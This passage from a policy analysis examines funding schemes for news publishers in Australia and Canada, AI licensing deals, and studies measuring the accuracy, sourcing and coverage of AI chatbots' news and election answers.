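Critics argue that these schemes reward companies for having been large before the internet. Capital Brief, an Australian business news site, has argued that the new levy could strengthen large publishers and sideline independents. It cited a count by the Public Interest Journalism Initiative of 183 newsrooms closed and 175 reduced. Capital Brief is an independent outlet with money at stake, but academics share the concern. *Australian laws to make tech companies pay for news will help* (Park and Fisher, 2026) lists favouring large outlets and excluding AI platforms among the levy's main problems.

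Publishers reply that large newsrooms employ most of the reporters. Paul Deegan of News Media Canada, whose members include Postmedia and Torstar, told Scire that the largest share of Canada's tax credit goes to the largest employers. A scheme that pays for reporters can hardly avoid giving the most to the companies that employ the most. A city newspaper with 200 journalists covers courts and legislatures that ten small sites together could not. If it closed, its readers would gain nothing from the money that had gone to smaller outlets.

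Critics and publishers disagree partly because critics look at who receives the money, while publishers look at where the journalists work. For public information, what matters is how many jobs exist only because of the payment. Suppose a publisher employs 100 reporters and a subsidy pays C$29,750 for each, or C$2.975 million in all. If the publisher would have kept 95 of them anyway, each extra job costs C$595,000. If it would have kept only 65, each extra job costs C$85,000, about one salary. The argument about incumbents depends on which figure is closer to the truth, and neither Australia nor Canada has produced the data to settle that.

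Paying publishers per journalist at least rewards hiring, whereas a publisher paid a lump sum under a secret contract gets the same amount whether it adds ten reporters or dismisses ten.

### Which pattern AI licensing follows

AI developers choose which publishers to pay, as platforms did under Australia's code, but they face no threat of arbitration. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has not explained how it chooses its preferred publishers. A small outlet outside the programme must either give its work away or risk disappearing from AI answers.

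*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) reports that OpenAI's deal with News Corp combines cash with credits for using OpenAI's own products. Credits can reduce a newsroom's software costs but can't be used to pay reporters. The paper also reports that Le Monde gives its journalists 25% of its AI revenue, and describes it as the first publisher to share such income directly. This rule guarantees that some of the money reaches the newsroom, but it also gives reporters a personal stake in the payments continuing.

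Developers also give grants to outlets that will never get a licence. In July 2026, OpenAI renewed a US$5 million commitment to the American Journalism Project, which funds non-profit local newsrooms, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). That is a fiftieth of the reported value of News Corp's deal. The grants support some work that uses AI, such as translation and data analysis, so they also introduce newsrooms to the kind of product OpenAI sells.

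### Dependence on the payer

More jobs depend on a payer's next decision when it covers more of each salary. In Canada, Deegan calculates that the tax credit and Google's money together bring a publisher about C$47,000 a year per journalist. That is 55% of the salary of a reporter paid C$85,000. The credit's higher rate is due to last until the end of 2028 and Google's exemption until October 2029, so Canadian newsrooms could lose much of both sources of money in less than a year.

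Meta objects that Australia's levy will entrench publishers' dependence on its money "at the very moment when adaptation matters most", as AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026) reports. The job cuts of 2024 partly support this, since publishers had come to rely on Meta's payments. They also show that the danger came from Meta being free to stop paying. Under the levy, publishers depend more on Parliament, which can also change the policy, but has to do so in public.

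### Softer coverage, or harsher

A payer might also expect friendly coverage. Tech Transparency Project's *Google's Media Takeover* reports that Google's media funding has largely tracked the legal and regulatory threats it faced. Many recipients told the group that their contracts barred them from discussing the details. This is evidence about Google's motives, but it doesn't show that anyone softened a story.

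In Canada, by contrast, two accounts suggest that a newspaper hoping to receive money from a platform has a reason to attack it. An analysis for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank sceptical of subsidies, examined newspaper coverage of Google's C$100 million deal. It found that the Toronto Star and especially the National Post had strongly promoted the Online News Act and vilified "tech giants". Geist (2023), who opposed the Act, says a news outlet dropped one of his opinion pieces because it contradicted the outlet's lobbying for the law, and he mentions other cases.

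Once the newspaper signs the contract, that reason weakens and the paper has something to lose. The media critic Jeff Jarvis called OpenAI's payments essentially hush money, according to The Decoder. So far the visible evidence doesn't support him, because writers at The Atlantic and Vox attacked their own employers' OpenAI deals. Readers couldn't see subtler effects, such as an investigation that an editor never assigns. Comparing how outlets covered OpenAI before and after signing with how similar outlets that never signed covered it over the same period would be more informative than anecdotes from either side.

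### Public money

Governments can pay newsrooms directly instead. Canada's budget of November 2026 would keep a tax credit at 35% of newsroom salaries, up to C$29,750 per journalist, rather than let it fall to 25% as planned, and would extend it to radio and television. These changes would cost C$501 million over five years and C$85 million a year after that, according to *Ottawa boosts journalism tax credit by $501M, extends eligibility to broadcasters* (Karadeglija, 2026). The budget would also make the Local Journalism Initiative, which pays for reporters in underserved communities, permanent at C$41 million a year. Parliament has to approve the budget, and the government has a majority.

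A tax credit is based on payroll, so it pays nothing for a reporter who has left. A hire at one outlet doesn't reduce the credit for others, but it does reduce their shares of Google's fixed sum. To qualify for the credit, an outlet must employ at least two journalists at arm's length from its owners, which excludes family-run papers. Outlets that an official advisory board recognises can also claim Google's money, so one decision may affect both sources of income.

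Small publishers tend to defend public support. Two of them wrote in Policy Magazine's *Keeping Canadian News Publishing Viable* that Google and Meta never called them when signing private deals with large publishers, and that federal help had kept many papers open. Peter Menzies, a former newspaper publisher and vice-chair of the CRTC, told CANADALAND (2026), in *Is the Carney Government Saving Journalism, or Just the Corporations Behind It?*, that the budget makes a temporary fix permanent. Miljan (2024) argues in *Federal Support for Journalism*, written for the free-market Fraser Institute, that every attempt to prop up the media has failed. The continued decline of newsrooms is weak evidence for that, since they might have shrunk faster without the money.

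The other worry is that government funding could compromise reporters' independence. Chris Arsenault of Western University interviewed 22 reporters whose salaries came from the Local Journalism Initiative. All of them said the funding did not influence their work, and they considered pressure from advertisers a more tangible threat. Two-thirds were concerned about how the funding might look to readers. One man, charged with breaking a Covid-19 rule, had dismissed a reporter's story about him because the government paid her. Reporters may not notice or admit their own bias, so the interviews are better evidence of how the funding looks than of whether it affects coverage. In a 2024 poll that the Macdonald-Laurier Institute cites, 76% of Canadians agreed that government funding could undermine journalistic objectivity.

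Grant conditions can affect journalism even without political interference. A newspaper on Prince Edward Island published a 32-part series on mental health and addiction, and the premier promised more funding in response. According to New Canadian Media, which receives money from the programme, the body that administers the grants then asked the editor why the newsroom had not produced its required five to seven stories a week.

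The government consulted on two of its programmes in 2026, but sent the questions mainly to organisations those programmes fund. Many respondents considered the arrangements independent enough (Geist, 2026, *The What, Me Worry?*), as one would expect from recipients of the funding.

### Independent funds and collective licences

Geist proposes replacing the Online News Act with a single fund at arm's length from government, so that newsrooms wouldn't depend on the goodwill of a platform or a minister. A general levy on platforms could pay for it, as Eisenberg's centre suggested in Australia. Somebody would still have to define journalism and appoint the fund's board, and a government short of money could cut the budget, as California's did. Canada would also have to replace Google's C$100 million a year, and a new levy would probably draw American trade objections, as Australia's has.

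Collective licensing needs no government money. The Copyright Clearance Center, an American organisation that sells businesses permission to copy published work, has added some AI rights to its annual licence, according to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026). A small publisher can earn something this way without negotiating. But the rights cover only use inside the companies that buy the licence, not public chatbots. If a collective divided its income by use, a report on a village planning meeting would earn almost nothing from its 300 readers, however much it mattered to them.

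## What happens to public knowledge when AI systems report the news

These arrangements also affect readers, because more of them now get the news from AI answers instead of the original articles.

### How many people get news from AI

A Reuters Institute survey found that 10% of people use chatbots for news every week, counting only stand-alone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Most of the growth since 2025 came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Use did not rise in Britain or the United States, according to Press Gazette (2026).

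Other surveys give higher figures. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found that a fifth of Britons use AI to access news, Ponsford (2026) reports in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*. The figures may differ depending on whether surveys count AI summaries in search results, which reach many people who never open a chatbot. About 60% of Americans say they read such summaries and about 10% say they get news from chatbots, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation. General use of chatbots is also growing, from a third of American adults in 2024 to about half now, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026).

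Younger people use chatbots for news the most, with 17% of the youngest age group doing so compared with 5% of the oldest. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, and 17% of non-users did.

### What readers gain

A chatbot can respond to each reader's needs in ways a newspaper can't. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 34% ask for summaries, a third ask whether a source is reliable, and 30% use them to make the news easier to understand. When the Reuters Institute asked why they use chatbots, 33% mentioned getting the news in their preferred language.

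The language benefit seems real. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on stories from the BBC's services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Accuracy was 89–91% in every language except Hindi, where it was 79%.

So far, chatbots mostly give more news to people who already follow it, and there is less evidence that they reach people who avoid it. Use is highest among the heaviest news consumers (18%) and much lower among people who get news only once a day (7%). That 7% may include the people who gain most, because someone who struggles to follow a long article about a budget gets little from the article alone.

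### How accurate the answers are

In the broadest test, from October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC asked journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries to judge answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major accuracy problems such as invented details or outdated information in 20% (EBU, 2025). Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The BBC had tested the assistants on its own earlier that year, and the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's tests fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC. The two organisations do not appear to have repeated the study in 2026.

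In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a narrower test of citation, giving eight AI search tools 200 news articles from 20 publishers and asking each tool to identify the article and credit its source. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*. ChatGPT Search answered every query but was completely right on only 28%. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong.

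Newer models did much better on plain questions of fact. Over 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues used an AI model to turn new BBC stories into 2,100 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, and tested the chatbots on them with web search on. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, and Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all passed 90%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. On a similar weekly quiz, the best systems had scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024.

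The answer options made the questions easier. On one day's questions, the chatbots got 87% right with the options and about 71% without them. The study didn't compare the chatbots with people, so it can't show whether a person with a search engine would have done better in the same time.

Questions about voting are harder, because the rules vary by state and county and often change. In June 2026 de la Fuente and colleagues asked six newer models about elections in ten American states. In English, 71% of answers to ordinary voters' questions were accurate and complete, 16% left out something a voter needed, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while models from xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta scored between 61% and 66%. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The researchers chose states where rules had recently changed or were in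 dispute, so the error rate is probably lower in the country as a whole.

A larger test, which NPR reported in November, gave similar results. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The group says it got comparable results on the web.

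OpenAI's products did much better than Anthropic's in both election tests, but GPT-5 had trailed Claude in February's news test. The ranking depends on the version and the kind of question, so a user can't easily tell which chatbot to trust. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of election answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained a factual error. The Next Web cites it as proof that the Tow Center's figures have not improved, but the Forum AI and Tow Center studies tested different tasks, and the BBC's repeated test did show progress.

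### Errors in an outlet's name

AI answers usually combine several pages and attach source names and links, so a mistake can credit an outlet with something it never reported. Sourcing was the most common significant problem in the EBU and BBC study, affecting 31% of answers. Press Gazette gives two examples. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a satirical segment on Radio France and linked to a YouTube video from The Telegraph. When asked whether Turkey is in the EU, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article that doesn't exist.

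A citation is weak evidence that an answer is right. Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often a model cited sources and how often it was correct. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers and came fifth of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and came third. But *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey in which publishers' names gave AI answers much of their credibility. If that is right, a newspaper's reputation can make an error more believable and then suffer when the error comes to light.

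Few readers check the sources behind AI answers. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The Reuters Institute's survey is a little more encouraging, because chatbot users who click are more likely than search users to say they want to verify the news.

Outdated copies cause a subtler version of the problem. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) notes that an AI search service may reuse a stored page to answer other people's questions, and that users can't tell whether an answer came from an old copy. If a newspaper names the wrong suspect at nine o'clock and corrects the story at ten, an answer written at noon from the earlier copy would repeat the error under the newspaper's name, and the newspaper would probably never find out.

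Suzgun and colleagues' findings suggest that AI systems would make fewer errors about the news if they found the right article more often. Of the 1,497 errors the researchers classified, 72% happened because the system found nothing useful or found a different report with different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right article.

### Which outlets the answers draw on

Licences and blocking both affect which outlets appear in AI answers. *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, analyses more than 2,500 links from four AI tools' answers to 100 news queries. ChatGPT used The Guardian, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers. The Telegraph appeared in 4%, The Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. The BBC, Britain's most widely used news outlet, did not appear in answers from ChatGPT or Gemini. According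 to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, OpenAI said it respected the choice of publishers that don't want their content in ChatGPT's responses.

Licensing deals don't fully explain which outlets AI tools cite. The Guardian is free to read, which makes it easy to use with or without a licence. Tobitt (2026) notes in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* that the BBC appeared in 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews and in 36% of Perplexity's answers, although it blocks Perplexity's crawlers. On average, each tool took 34% of its news citations from a single outlet. A reader who relied on one tool would see a narrower range of outlets than on a newsstand, and the dominant outlet would depend on the tool.

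Blocking AI crawlers could also leave AI systems with worse material. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of sites that a media-rating organisation classes as sources of misinformation. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% disallowed at least one AI crawler entirely, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that some news sites blocked all the popular AI crawlers except that of a company with which they had a licensing deal.

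The size of the effect is uncertain. If AI systems lost access to every reputable site that turned away at least one crawler, the sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues could reach would include about two reputable sites for each misinformation site, instead of five. This is a worst case, because even the strictest site named only 54 of the 63 crawlers on the researchers' list. Sites can also block crawlers without using robots.txt. When the researchers' software identified itself as Anthropic's main crawler, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused to serve it a page.

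The study did not cover what models learn or write, and other evidence suggests that blocking by a single outlet does little damage to accuracy. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, yet it answered 90% of the questions about BBC stories correctly because other sites carried the same facts. Losing an outlet probably matters more for which stories are selected and the perspective on them, which the test didn't measure.

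### Planted propaganda

Propagandists can exploit what ISD calls data voids, topics with little authoritative information, because a system that searches for such a topic may find only the pages they planted. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Euronews, July 2026) reported a case of chatbots relying on such a source. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, the Arabic service of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, was among the sites GPT-4o mini cited most for questions in Arabic.

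Chatbots now resist well-known falsehoods fairly well. When NewsGuard, which rates news sites, put known false claims to 11 leading models in 2025, 28% of the responses contained false information. In a June 2026 test by de la Fuente and colleagues, no model endorsed a misleading claim about elections more than 4% of the time. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, and the chatbots did better (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Every chatbot caught the false premise in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The comparison with search engines counts in the chatbots' favour because many people would otherwise have used one.

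AI systems do much worse when the false detail is new and small. Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 questions about recent news, for instance by crediting a figure to the wrong research group. Each question had six options, including that there was not enough information to answer.

| Model | Correct on ordinary questions, all languages | Correct with a false detail, in English | Noticed the false detail |
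|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |

The two sets of results are consistent, because a system can usually find a published rebuttal of a famous falsehood but won't find one for a freshly altered detail. Planted propaganda should therefore work best on small subjects that few journalists cover. The researchers designed their questions to mislead, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users get wrong answers.

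### Less reporting to draw on

AI answers could also reduce the supply of reporting they depend on, by taking visits and income from the publishers that produce it. Publishers expect to lose 43% of their search traffic over three years, according to IPPR. They have a stake in the dispute, but the randomised experiment with Google's AI Overviews found roughly similar losses on searches that showed an Overview.

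AI answers rely heavily on local newsrooms, which have weak finances and few licensing deals. In the study by Innovating for the Public Good, local and regional outlets supplied 17% of all citations and national ones 10.8%. When the questions repeated attacks on a candidate, the local share rose to 31%. *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief* (2026), by Higher Ground Labs, a fund that backs campaign technology, also reports that local non-profit newsrooms strongly influenced the models during California's primary.

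AI systems already struggle where coverage is thin. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, failed searches clustered around very local details, such as village incidents and statements by little-known people. Suzgun and colleagues also cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers, which found that about 9% of new articles were partly or wholly AI-generated, mostly in smaller, local outlets and rarely with disclosure. Such an article may still rest on a reporter's work, but a chatbot that cites it adds little independent confirmation.

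Theory doesn't settle whether knowledge will shrink overall. *When Search Eats the Web* cites one model in which shared knowledge can collapse because AI removes the incentive to learn, and another in which quality can rise because AI takes over the easy tasks.

No study has yet measured whether AI answers get worse as newsrooms close, and the existing accuracy tests would miss much of the effect because their questions come from published articles, official rules or common searches. If nobody investigates a council's contract with the mayor's brother-in-law, no test will include a question about it. A chatbot could therefore keep scoring 95% while the amount of news it was tested on fell.

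### Whether anyone would notice

Most Canadian users of Facebook and Instagram did not know that Meta had blocked news outlets on those platforms. Missing news may be even harder to spot in a chatbot, because it writes a complete-looking answer from whatever sources remain. IPPR checked thousands of links to find that the BBC was absent from ChatGPT, and someone reading one answer at a time would have little chance of noticing.

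If a developer withdrew all of a country's news, as Meta did, people who asked about last night's vote would be more likely to notice. But many answers would still seem reasonable. With web search off, the chatbots in Suzgun and colleagues' test got 51–61% of the English multiple-choice questions right, compared with 89–97% with search on. During California's primary, some answers written without a web search discussed a candidate's 2020 presidential campaign but didn't mention that he was now running for governor.

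In Canada, screenshots and influencers partly filled the gap left by news. The Hindi results are the closest evidence of what would replace news in AI answers. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for questions in Hindi, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the models relied on English-language maritime sites, which gave 10–12%. Part of the Hindi gap may come from the test itself, which sent its queries from American servers and included more local stories in Hindi. Even so, the example shows that a foreign source can replace a local one without the user knowing.

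Social media is another likely substitute. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, only Meta's model tended to cite it, mainly Facebook and Instagram. A Meta assistant without licensed Canadian news might answer Canadians' questions from posts on services where Canadian outlets can't publish. In that test, answers that cited social media were wrong about as often as the others, but the questions were about voting rules, for which official pages are easy to find.

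Canada's experience with false information was less alarming, because links to known misinformation sites fell in political Facebook groups after the block. That finding may not carry over to AI. When a Facebook group loses its news links, nobody has to replace them, but a chatbot usually answers a question it is asked. It can decline, which at least lets the user know that something is missing, but also leaves the question unanswered. In the October election study, 32% of answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, against 14% for the same questions in English.

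### Terms that would reduce the risks

Britain requires Google only to take reasonable steps to attribute its sources, and publishers could ask AI developers for more. A contract could require a link beside each claim and forbid the developer to credit an outlet with anything its article doesn't contain. Auditors could check compliance using a toolkit published by the EBU and BBC, which classifies attribution failures such as invented links and syndicated stories credited to the wrong outlet. Clearer attribution would help readers find errors but would not make the answers more accurate.

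A correction duty would require a developer to replace its stored copy of a page with the current version within a set time after the publisher flagged a change. Publishers could also ask for a channel to report false credits, with a deadline for removing them. These terms would require little work from developers, who would have to act only on pages that publishers had flagged.

Both duties would work better with usage data. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* notes that a publisher charging for each fetch can't tell how many answers that fetch served. Its researchers could trace pages into answers only because they had put a unique code in each page. A record of which articles appear in which answers, in a format like SPUR's, would let a newspaper find misquotations as well as price its work. Researchers with the same data could see whether paid partners crowd out other outlets.

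A rule against favouring paid partners would address that problem more directly, but developers may regard prominence as part of what they are selling. IPPR recommends collective licences that cover a wide range of publishers and standard labels that show where an answer came from. A label could also show when a major outlet has opted out.

Bargaining can do less about propaganda. A deal can bring in outlets that cover the subjects propagandists target, but developers have mostly signed large publishers, which are the least likely to cover a village or a small language community. Developers do pay for accuracy in some cases. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced live vote counts from AP and voting information from Democracy Works, an American non-profit. To protect original reporting, payments would also have to depend on how many reporters a publisher employs,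 a condition that private licences rarely include.

Contract terms protect only the publishers that have a contract. A bargaining code could extend those terms to every eligible outlet and require developers to publish accuracy figures. Britain's regulator gave up on requiring such figures from Google because the rule would have bound only one company. That objection would not apply to a code covering all the large developers.
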